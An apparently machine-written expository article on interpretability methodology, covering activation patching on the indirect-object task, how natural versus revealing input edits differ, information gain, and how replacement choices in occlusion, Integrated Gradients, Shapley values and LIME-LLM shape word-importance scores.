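# Choosing input edits to study language models: staying close to natural text versus learning more about the mechanism

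## What an input edit measures, and why natural and revealing edits can differ

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. It learns the rules for doing this in training, rather than having engineers write them, and they are stored as millions or billions of numbers that nobody can understand just by reading them. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the procedure behind those numbers, therefore relies on experiments. In one of the most common, researchers run the model on a text, edit the text, run the model again and compare the results.

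An input edit changes the text given to a model, or the numbers that encode that text as it enters the model. An intervention instead overwrites numbers further inside while the model is running. Much of the disagreement about edits comes from the difficulty of keeping the text natural while still learning which explanation of the model's behaviour is right. If the edited text resembles the text the model learned from, the model's reaction is probably part of its normal working, but ordinary text often fits several explanations equally well. Stranger text can help distinguish between these explanations, but it can also trigger behaviour that the model never shows in ordinary use, in which case the experiment explains that behaviour instead of the model's normal working.

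### The parts of a model, and a task to study them on

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with an embedding, a fixed list of numbers for that token, and adds a second list that marks the token's position. The result passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is still the field's standard model to study, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention head moves information between positions. At each token, it assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, then brings in information from each in proportion to its weight. An MLP layer transforms the numbers at each position separately. Heads and MLP layers all add their output to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses that total to compute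 a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. The numbers that a component produces on a given input are its activation.

Much of the research on edits uses a task called indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", an English reader would continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built sentences like this from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They then traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, meaning a subset of the model's components that, on their account, carries it out. In outline, some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, others pass this information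 to the end of the sentence, and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

The task is still used. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives practical reasons for choosing it: the answer is a single token, so success is easy to score, and the names, places and sentence patterns vary in controlled ways.

### From total effect to indirect effect

If the sentence about John and Mary is the clean prompt, changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt, "When John and Mary went to the office, Mary gave a book to", and changes the right answer to "John". The new prompt is called "corrupted" by convention, though it is good English.

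The two runs are usually compared by their logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in both runs. On the sentences of Wang and colleagues, the logit of the correct name is higher by 3.56 on average. The corrupted prompt is the same kind of sentence with the roles reversed, so its logit difference should average about −3.56. The total effect of an edit is the output on the edited input minus the output on the original, which here is about −7.1.

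Effects can also be measured as proportions. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, measured gender bias as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", or the reverse for professions stereotyped as male. After "The nurse said that", the model gave 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, a total effect of 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. They point out that a researcher can run the same model on both versions of a sentence, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it. On the full set of professions, the average total effect was 112 for a trained GPT-2 small and 0.12 for an untrained copy with random weights, so the effect comes from training.

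A total effect establishes that the swap mattered but not where in the model it mattered. Activation patching is a way to find out. It copies a component's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another, and needs three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save the activation of one component, say an attention head.
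3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but overwrite that head's activation with the saved one. Everything downstream of the head is then computed afresh from the altered value.

Write $Y(x, m)$ for the output when the prompt is $x$ and the component's activation is $m$, and $M(x)$ for the activation the component takes by itself on prompt $x$. The indirect effect is the output of the patched run minus the output of the clean run:

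$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(x, M(x_{\text{corr}})) - Y(x, M(x))$$

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) defines the importance of a component this way. A strongly negative value for a head means that the head carries information that the swap changed and that the answer depends on. In the gender study, these effects were so concentrated that patching 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them.

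Many experiments instead copy clean activations into the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, do this and measure how much of the original answer comes back, on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is full recovery. The two directions can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show with a toy case in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose a component C gives the right output only if A and B both give it correct information. Corrupting either A or B breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one of them in a corrupted run has no effect, because the other is still wrong. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either is enough, and corrupting only one does no harm. Copying corrupted activations in therefore tests whether a component is necessary, and copying clean ones in tests whether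 it is sufficient.

The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" has two advantages over the simpler-looking probability of "Mary". First, it cancels the effect of components that raise the logits of all names equally. These components matter to the sentence but don't help the model choose between the two names. Second, probability can't fall below zero, so a further drop is hard to detect when it is already low. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs with swapped words, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, and they missed a head that normally works against the right answer when they measured probability, but found it when they measured the logit difference.

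Heimersheim and Nanda single out a weakness of the logit difference, which is that it also changes when a patch merely damages the model. In the example above, a complete reversal changes it from 3.56 to −3.56. A patch that destroys the model's ability to tell the names apart changes it to 0, which is half the change of a complete reversal, even though the patch carries no information about John or Mary. Looking at the two logits separately guards against mistaking this damage for a partial reversal.

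Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If the edit replaces the second "John" with a third name, such as "Alice", no name repeats, and patching picks out components that help detect whether a name repeats. An indirect effect therefore depends on the pair of prompts as well as the component, and the circuit found can change when the pair changes.

### In distribution, relative to what

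Researchers often call an edit "in distribution" or "out of distribution", but these terms mean little unless they specify which of at least three distributions they mean.

An input can be called in-distribution relative to the text that the model trained on. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) call an input out of distribution if it does not come from the training data, or from the fine-tuning data if the model was fine-tuned. Another reference is the task's dataset, which sets a much narrower standard. Zhang and Nanda use it when they describe their word swaps as in-distribution, meaning that a corrupted prompt has the same distribution as a fresh draw of clean prompts. A third reference is the text that the model would plausibly write itself, given what comes before. Text that meets this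 standard is called on-policy.

Whether an edit counts as natural depends on the standard used. Wang and colleagues put a short sentence about Mary having a good day between the two halves of the story, so that both names occurred twice. The result is ordinary English, but no template in their dataset produces it. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so added length does not account for the errors. The model's own output also differs from the dataset. The task treats the right name as the only correct continuation, but GPT-2 small gives it an average probability of 49%, so about half of the model's own continuations would begin with another token. The difference grows with longer passages, where a fluent, sensible sentence can be one that this model would hardly ever write.

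### Measuring the shift

Distribution shift is how much an edited input, or the internal state it produces, differs from the chosen reference, and no single number fully measures it.

Text likelihood is the most direct measure of how natural a text is. A language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and the average log probability measures how expected the whole text is. A score from a large general model approximates closeness to training text, while a score from the model under study indicates whether that model might have generated the text itself. But likelihood doesn't reliably separate strange text from text that is merely rare. An ordinary sentence about people with uncommon names scores badly, while a nonsense phrase repeated twenty times scores well because the repeats soon become predictable. Averaging also hides a single bizarre token in a long prompt.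 Likelihood can't be computed at all when the edit adds noise to the embeddings, because there is no text to score.

Another measure is how far accuracy falls on edited inputs. Deleting "Mary" from the prompt will lower accuracy even if the remaining sentence is natural, because the prompt no longer contains the answer. Hase and colleagues credit Sara Hooker and colleagues with the general objection that accuracy may fall because the edited inputs differ from the training data or because they have lost information, and the Measured drop can't distinguish the two. Hase and colleagues find this argument too weak, because for a given trained model the edit plainly did cause the fall. Their concern is that on inputs unlike anything in training, the model's answer depends heavily on chance factors such as its random starting values, which nobody expects an explanation of learned behaviour to reflect.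 Accuracy can also hold steady while the internals change. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over their function.

That leaves looking inside, at the distance between activations on edited and ordinary inputs. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each component's ordinary activations. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance of a new activation $a$ from their mean $\mu$,

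$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

where $\Sigma$ records how much ordinary activations vary in each direction and how those variations go together. By default the library flags anything with $D$ above 2. Such a cut-off suits a single number. In a space of $d$ dimensions even typical draws from a Gaussian lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$, which is 8 for the 64 numbers that each head of GPT-2 small works with, so the ordinary activations have to supply the yardstick. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, provide one when they compare natural activations with altered ones. They use the Earth Mover's Distance, the least total movement that would turn one cloud of points into the other, and set it beside the distance between two natural samples.

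A distance, however calibrated, measures only the size of a shift. Grant and colleagues show that a large shift doesn't affect the output if its direction has no effect on later layers, but that an unnatural activation can trigger a normally inactive pathway. Distances also miss mismatched combinations of activations. In the patched run described earlier, the head's activation comes from a run on an ordinary sentence, so it looks natural on its own. But the rest of the model is processing a different sentence, and possibly no prompt would produce the two together.

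### How much an edit can teach

Whether an edit is natural and whether its result would settle anything are different matters. Statisticians have a measure for the latter, expected information gain, which *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) traces to Dennis Lindley in 1956. It is the average amount by which an experiment's result will reduce uncertainty about the thing under study. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, define it for any experiment whose possible results one can predict under each hypothesis. With $H$ for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, the gain from an edit is

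$$\text{EIG} = H(\text{hypothesis}) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{result}}\big[H(\text{hypothesis} \mid \text{result})\big]$$

When two hypotheses are equally likely, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which is true, so an edit can yield at most 1 bit of information.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose one hypothesis is that GPT-2 small avoids whichever name has occurred twice ("repetition"), and a rival is that it always returns the name that came second in the opening clause ("order"). Both predict "Mary" on the clean prompt. Renaming the characters Alice and Bob throughout produces a natural sentence, but both hypotheses then predict "Bob", so the edit yields 0 bits. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" is just as natural, and now repetition predicts "John" while order still predicts "Mary". Suppose the model follows either rule imperfectly, so that its answer changes with probability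 0.9 under repetition and 0.1 under order. A researcher who starts at even odds will end up 90% sure of one hypothesis whichever result appears. Uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47, a gain of about 0.53 bits.

Now suppose that only an unnatural edit can separate the two hypotheses, and that in half the runs it makes the model choose between the two answers at random. The probability of a change becomes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 under one hypothesis and 0.3 under the other. The expected gain falls to about 0.12 bits, less than a quarter of what it was. The researcher can make up for this by running more prompts, because changes are still more likely under the hypothesis that predicts them, so the accumulated evidence will tend to favor the correct one.

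A breakdown is much more misleading when it resembles one hypothesis's prediction. Suppose the numbers are the same, order is true, and the model always changes its answer when it breaks down. Changes now occur in 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 55% of runs. A researcher who does not know about the breakdown counts each change as evidence of 9 to 1 for repetition and each unchanged answer as 9 to 1 against it. If 100 independent runs give 55 changes and 45 unchanged answers, the odds in favour of the false hypothesis are $9^{10}$, more than three billion to one. More runs make the error worse. The only warning sign is that 55% fits neither the predicted 90% nor the predicted 10%, which a researcher will miss by looking only at which hypothesis is ahead. Grant and colleagues describe the same danger inside the network, where an unnatural activation can trigger a hidden pathway and give "misleadingly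 confirmatory" behaviour.

The formula doesn't test the hypotheses' predictions, so it gives no protection if they are wrong. Rainforth and colleagues warn that designs chosen for information gain can fail badly when the assumed model is wrong. In their extreme example, an experimenter who assumes a straight-line relationship will always find the two ends of the range most informative and never measure the middle, where a curve would show. A related mistake is possible with input edits, because two hypotheses about a language model may disagree most on bizarre inputs, where there is least reason to think that either describes what the model does.

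Staying with natural text avoids that risk, but natural text sometimes cannot answer the question. In the sentences of Wang and colleagues, the repeated name is always the subject of the second clause, so no sentence from that dataset can show whether a head responds to repetition or to grammatical role. To check the heads that they believed were detecting duplicates, they ran GPT-2 small on sequences of random tokens and found that two of the heads still attended strongly to an earlier copy of the current token. These sequences are about as unnatural as an input can be, but they have no grammar, so grammar cannot explain the result. The test alone would not show whether the heads do the same thing in real sentences, but the researchers had already seen the same attention pattern there.

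## Deleting, masking or rewriting words to find which ones matter

To find out which words an answer depended on, researchers remove a word from the input and measure how much the output changes. But removing a word always leaves some other text in its place, and the result depends on what that text is.

### Scoring words, and grading the scores

A word-importance score is a number meant to express how much an input word contributed to the output. Suppose a sentiment classifier reads "The plot drags but the acting is superb" and gives "positive" a probability of 0.92, which falls to 0.35 without "superb". The simplest score for "superb" is the drop, 0.57. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same method, occlusion, for models that generate text, where the quantity measured may be the log probability of a generated token.

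Integrated Gradients, a rival method, doesn't remove words outright. It starts from a baseline, an embedding that stands for the absence of a word, and moves in a straight line to the word's real embedding, adding up how sensitive the output is at each step. For one number $x_i$ in the embedding, with baseline $b_i$ and model output $f$, the score is

$$A_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(b + \alpha(x-b))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

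and the word's score is the sum over all the numbers in its embedding. The method still needs a choice of what absence looks like, because the baseline does the job that the replacement does in occlusion.

Methods often disagree about the same text, so researchers need a way to grade them. Two common measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that give reasons for their predictions. Both start from a set of words $C$ that a method has picked out as important. Let $\hat{y}$ be the model's original answer, $x_C$ the text with only the chosen words kept, and $x_{\setminus C}$ the text with only the chosen words replaced. Then

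$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_C)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{\setminus C})$$

A good set of words has a low sufficiency score, because the model stays about as confident when given only those words, and a high comprehensiveness score, because its confidence falls sharply without them. If the model's confidence is 0.89 with "superb" alone, the word scores 0.03 for sufficiency and 0.57 for comprehensiveness. Hase and colleagues average each measure over sets containing 5% to 50% of the text. Every sufficiency test removes at least half the text, so the score depends heavily on how the model handles missing text.

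When a model generates text, researchers must also decide which words can receive credit. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied Integrated Gradients to a language model's answers to 120 factual questions. Each token the model writes becomes an input for the next one, and these generated tokens received 29% of the total importance, compared with 25% for the words of the question. Reading the scores as an account of the prompt would therefore underrate the question. When Nguyen held the model's own words fixed and gave credit only to the prompt, about half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed. Neither ranking is wrong, because they divide credit among different sets of tokens.

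### What to put in the gap

The simplest edit is deletion. Without "drags", the example becomes "The plot but the acting is superb", which is no longer grammatical. Deletion also shortens the text and shifts every later word, and Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, warn that such changes in form can affect the scores directly. They say that how to choose a replacement is still unresolved.

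Other edits keep the length fixed. Researchers can replace the word with a special mask token or set its embedding to zero. They can also leave the text unchanged and set the attention mask so that no other position can attend to the word, though this is only loosely an input edit. Researchers also add random noise to the embedding, mainly to locate components of the model.

How unusual these edits are for a model depends on its training. BERT, the 2018 model used in many of the studies below, was trained to guess words hidden behind a mask token, so masked text resembles its training data. GPT-style models are trained only to predict the next token and are not normally given masks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this point about baselines for Integrated Gradients. Its model is a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked positions,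 so its mask token has a learned meaning of "no information here". GPT-style models have no equivalent, and never learned to treat a zero embedding or a padding token as missing information. Even with a learned mask, Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the mask's embedding to the word's, and the points in between correspond to no token.

The remaining option is infilling, in which a second language model uses the surviving words to fill the gap with something plausible, perhaps "fine" or "wooden". The score from a single fill depends on chance, so some methods average the prediction over many fills. Infilling is the only one of these edits that is meant to produce natural text, but every fill has its own meaning. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* advises comparing methods only when they use the same replacement.

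### Describing the model or the data

Researchers also choose different replacements because they disagree about what importance means. They have argued about this mainly in terms of Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

Imagine players who join a team one at a time, and let $v(S)$ be what the team earns when its members are the set $S$. Each player gets credit for the change in earnings at the moment of joining. That change depends on who has already joined, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. With $d$ players, the credit of player $i$ is

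$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{R}\big[v(S_R \cup \{i\}) - v(S_R)\big]$$

where $R$ runs over the orders and $S_R$ is the set of players who join before $i$ in that order. The credits add up to what the full team earns minus what an empty team earns.

When this approach is used to explain a model, the players are the model's inputs, and $v(S)$ is the output one would expect knowing only the inputs in $S$. There are two ways to fill in the unknown inputs. Independent replacement draws values from their usual range and ignores the known inputs. The other method respects correlations by drawing only values that occur together with the known inputs. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) call the first method "interventional" and the second "observational". "Interventional" here does not mean intervening on activations.

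Suppose the model $f = x_1$ has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are always equal, either both +1 or both −1 with equal chance. The input to explain is (1, 1). Under both rules for filling in unknown inputs, the expected output is 0 when neither input is known and 1 when $x_1$ is known. The rules differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. Independent replacement draws $x_1$ at random, so the expected output is 0. The rule that respects the correlation sets $x_1$ to 1 to match $x_2$, so the expected output is 1. An input's credit is the change in expected output when it becomes known, averaged over the two orders. Under independent replacement, $x_1$ adds 1 in either order and $x_2$ adds nothing, so their credits are 1 and 0. Under the other rule, whichever input becomes known first adds 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 1/2.

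The function $g = x_1 + 3(x_1 - x_2)$, which equals $4x_1 - 3x_2$, gives the same output as $f$ on every input that can occur, because the bracket is zero on all real data. Respecting the correlation again gives credits of 1/2 and 1/2. Independent replacement also evaluates $g$ at (1, −1), where its output is 7, and at (−1, 1), where it is −7, so the credits become 4 and −3.

| Model and replacement | Expected output, $x_1$ known | Expected output, $x_2$ known | Expected output, both known | Credit of $x_1$ | Credit of $x_2$ |
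|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$, independent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $f$, respecting correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $g$, independent | 4 | −3 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| $g$, respecting correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the 3 in $g$ were a million, the model would still behave exactly like $f$ on real data, but the independent credits would be 1,000,001 and −1,000,000.

Independent replacement correctly shows that $f$ ignores $x_2$ and $g$ doesn't. An engineer who wants to know what each program computes, or how it will behave if the two inputs ever differ, needs to know this, and credits of 1/2 and 1/2 hide it. But the 4 and −3 come from inputs that never occur, so a user who concluded from them that $x_2$ counts heavily against the answer would misunderstand how the model works on real data. Integrated Gradients has the same problem, even though its path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) stays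 on the line $x_1 = x_2$. At each point it measures the effect of changing one input alone, so it also gives 4 and −3 for $g$.

Researchers disagree about whether replacements should respect correlations between inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent replacement for almost all uses, because the correlation-respecting rule confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite view for risk management, where independent replacement can give highly correlated inputs implausibly large credits. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) concludes that researchers should avoid the correlation-respecting rule altogether.

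Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the use. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but the correlation-respecting rule still gave it credit because it correlates with the inputs. This misrepresents the model's formula, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a model is using stand-ins for race or sex.

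For a bank's loan decisions, they prefer independent replacement. They ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of score, then set the features to their average values one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the independent scores. This is weak evidence because, in a linear model, the independent score is exactly the feature's weight times its distance from the average. That is also how much the prediction changes when the feature is set to its average, so the independent scores were almost certain to do better on this test.

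They prefer the correlation-respecting rule for finding the genes behind a drug response. They simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The correlation-respecting scores recovered more of the 40 than independent replacement did. But independent replacement did about as well when they used a different model, which spreads its weight over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while the correlation-respecting calculation took six hours. They conclude that independent replacement suits most cases where the aim is to explain the model itself.

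That is usually the aim with language models, but words are unusually strongly correlated. An infilling model that has to replace "Francisco" after "San" will often put it back. The output then doesn't change, and "Francisco" gets a low score even if the model under study relies on it. Deletion and masking avoid this, but the inputs they produce may be as irrelevant to normal use as (1, −1) is to $g$.

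Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, attempted a compromise. They draw replacements independently but discard any combination outside a region $Z$ where real data lie, which they call the data manifold:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\ X \in Z\big]$$

"Do" means that the researcher sets the inputs in $S$ by hand rather than observing them. In one test, the output depended only on the first of two inputs with a correlation of 0.85. The correlation-respecting rule gave the second input more credit than the first on over 30% of data points, and the compromise did so on 4%. The researchers then altered the model only outside $Z$, so that it used the second input there. Independent replacement now favoured the wrong input on more than half the points, and the compromise did so on about 10%.

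A dishonest developer could exploit this weakness of independent replacement. Taufiq and colleagues used an attack devised by Slack and colleagues to build a classifier for data on 6,172 criminal defendants. The classifier relied only on race for realistic inputs and only on irrelevant columns for unrealistic ones. Independent replacement ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race. The compromise never ranked an irrelevant column first, and it ranked race first for most defendants.

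In the example with $f$ and $g$, however, the compromise makes no difference. With impossible pairs excluded, $x_1$ must be 1 whenever $x_2$ is 1, so each input gets a credit of 1/2 in both models. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that their method describes causes less accurately when real data cover only a small part of the possible inputs. They guarantee zero credit for an unused input only if the values allowed for each input don't depend on the others. Text is an extreme case, because almost any independent draw of words is nonsense. The draws that remain after the nonsense is removed are probably close to what an infilling model would have written.

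### How random starting values get into the scores

Hase and colleagues objected in 2021 that a model's random starting values influence its answers to unfamiliar inputs. Their objection depends on what readers take a score to mean. They call an explanation socially misaligned, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, if it conveys a different kind of information from the kind people expect. They assume people expect word scores to show what the model learned from its data. As an example, they imagine a BERT model that has learned to judge the sentiment of single words, which a researcher then explains by masking. Every masked input is the same lone mask token, which never appears in the sentiment data, so the model could not have learned from that data how to classify it. The model's random starting values and its designers' settings largely determine that classification, which enters every score.

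The example with two equal inputs shows how this happens. Suppose a model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is trained to output $x_1$ by gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Since the inputs are always equal, every step changes both weights by the same amount, so training brings their sum to 1 without changing the difference between them. A model that starts with weights of 0.3 and −0.5 ends with 0.9 and 0.1, and one that starts with −0.4 and 0.2 ends with 0.2 and 0.8. The two models give the same output on all real data, but independent replacement gives $x_1$ most of the credit in the first and $x_2$ most of it in the second, only because their random starting weights differed.

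This doesn't make the scores false, since the second model does put more weight on $x_2$, and an engineer responsible for that model may want to know. The argument also assumes something about what people expect, which Hase and colleagues did not test. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) offers a little evidence on how people receive such scores. Analysts in that study gave the highest clarity ratings to a kind of Shapley value that treats every absent input as independent, although it makes impossible inputs more common. They may have found the scores clear without understanding where they came from.

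Hase and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and the closely related RoBERTa on two tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each model from ten random seeds, replaced 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, and measured accuracy under five replacement methods. The mask token and the attention mask lowered accuracy least. On sentiment, zero embeddings lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token did, and deletion lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.72 points more than the attention mask did. Infilling, which replaces the missing words with likely ones and averages the results, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

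Their remedy was to make the edits familiar to the model by adding a second copy of every example in fine-tuning, with the same label but with 50% to 95% of its words replaced. This lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 0.7 points on average but raised accuracy on edited text by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacements almost disappeared.

Comprehensiveness scores fell too. When the researchers chose words by random search, which tries many sets and keeps the best, scores fell by up to 24.16 points, from 55.78 to 31.62 on a set of yes-or-no questions. Hase and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar inputs making it easier to find a set of words whose removal makes the model's confidence drop sharply. If they are right, much of the original 55.78 reflected the model's trouble with missing words rather than the importance of the words removed.

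That is probably part of the explanation, but the extra training also changes what the model relies on. A model trained to predict the label from a twentieth of the words learns to use whatever evidence is left, so losing the most important words should hurt its performance less. The experiment cannot separate this real change from the removal of an artefact. The extra training also doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model as it stands.

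The retraining test that Hooker and colleagues proposed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) removes the top-ranked inputs from every example, trains new models on the edited data and measures how far accuracy falls. Training accustoms the new models to the gaps, but *GANMEX* (2020) points out that their accuracy is more a measure of which inputs matter in the dataset than of what the original model did. If the test removed $x_1$ from the two-input example, a new model would use $x_2$ instead and lose no accuracy, although $f$ used only $x_1$. Hooker and colleagues note this weakness for fully redundant inputs. In images, the new model can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, according to *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019). *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that the test persistently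 favours blurry importance maps.

### Whether lost accuracy measures strangeness

Infilling did surprisingly badly in the comparison by Hase and colleagues, given that it is the only one of the five replacements designed to produce natural text. This may be because they used accuracy as a proxy for how unfamiliar the edited text was. All five methods replaced the same words, so they attributed any difference in accuracy to the replacement. That would be reasonable if the replacements carried no evidence about sentiment, but infilled words do. If "superb" becomes "wooden", the classifier should switch to "negative", but this would be scored as an error. When 80% of the words are replaced, the infilling model writes most of the review. The 10-point gap is therefore poor evidence that infilled text is unfamiliar.

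Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured unfamiliarity by likelihood instead. They studied a general instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b, a small GPT-style model from Google, and a version fine-tuned for each classification task. They counted an edited text as out of distribution if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than 99% of a sample of 200 original texts. For infilling, they trained three other language models to fill gaps with text that would change the classifier's answer. The table gives the share of edited film reviews that were out of distribution when a gradient-based method chose which words to edit, averaged over edits to between 10% and 50% of the words.

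| Replacement | General Gemma | Fine-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown word" token | 97.5% | 0.6% |
| Mask token | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Attention mask | 80.9% | 0.1% |
| Deletion | 19.9% | 0.3% |
| Infilling, three models | 1.4% to 8.3% | 0.4% to 1.1% |

The ranking for the general model is nearly the reverse of the earlier one. The mask token was among the best choices for BERT but is among the worst here, as expected from how the two models were trained. Deletion looks fairly safe in the table, but its figure rose to 81.4% when the words were chosen by a method based on Shapley values.

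The figures for the fine-tuned model are harder to believe, because a review with half its words masked is plainly unlike the reviews in the dataset. The fine-tuned model's likelihoods probably no longer measure how unusual a text is. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh interpret the figures as showing that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to corrupted text, and they cite evidence that it erodes the general knowledge of language that a model needs to detect such changes.

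The choice of replacement also affected which importance method came out best. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh scored each method by the share of words that had to change before the classifier's answer flipped, with lower being better. For the fine-tuned model, the methods ranked similarly whichever replacement was used. For the general model, only the three infilling models gave similar rankings. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take this agreement as a point in favour of infilling, but all three models learned to fill gaps from the same kind of examples and may tend to fill them in similar ways. The differences between methods were also small. On film reviews, the better methods needed changes to about 41% of the words, compared with about 45% when words were chosen at random.

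### Fluent rewrites and the claim to isolate a word

Since infilling brings in new evidence, a natural next step is to control what that evidence is. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, do this with a modified version of LIME, a popular method from 2016. LIME deletes many random sets of words from a text, runs the classifier on each result and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words survived. It chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

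$$\sum_i \pi(x_i)\,\big(f(x_i) - w \cdot z_i\big)^2 + \Omega(w)$$

where $x_i$ is an edited text and $z_i$ is a list with a 1 for each original word that survived and a 0 for each that didn't. The factor $\pi$ makes texts close to the original count for more, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the weights simple. The weight of each word is its importance score.

LIME-LLM keeps the linear model but has Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill the gaps. Claude writes one text for each pattern of gaps and must leave all the other words unchanged. An earlier method, LLiMe, lets a language model paraphrase the whole text, which can change vocabulary, grammar and tone at once. LIME-LLM uses 20 edited texts for each input. Claude fills the gaps in half of them to preserve the classifier's label and in the other half to change it. When the aim is to change the label, its instructions forbid replacing important words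 with synonyms.

Mihaila and colleagues tested this on 150 texts that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly, and compared the scores with the words people had marked as justifying the label. The table gives the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one (the ROC-AUC). Random scores would give 0.5.

| Method | Sentiment | Toxicity | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
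| Partition SHAP (Shapley values) | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues report gains over LIME of 34%, 87% and 135%, but the two larger gains start from a baseline well below chance. Reversing LIME's rankings would give 0.664 on toxicity and 0.745 on grammar, both better than LIME-LLM. They say that text with deleted words provides no signal about grammar, but in that case LIME would score about 0.5. Its score of 0.255 suggests that the signal is there but has the wrong sign. Integrated Gradients is a more useful comparison, and LIME-LLM beats it by only 0.016, 0.048 and 0.058. On a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, Integrated Gradients scores higher than LIME-LLM on sentiment and toxicity, and Partition SHAP, which deletes words, also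 scores higher on sentiment.

Agreement with people is an indirect test, because people highlight the words that justify a label, which need not be the words the classifier used. If a classifier relied on something irrelevant, a correct explanation would identify it and score lower as a result. LIME-LLM can also match people's choices without revealing anything about the classifier, because it tends to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, which people also tend to highlight.

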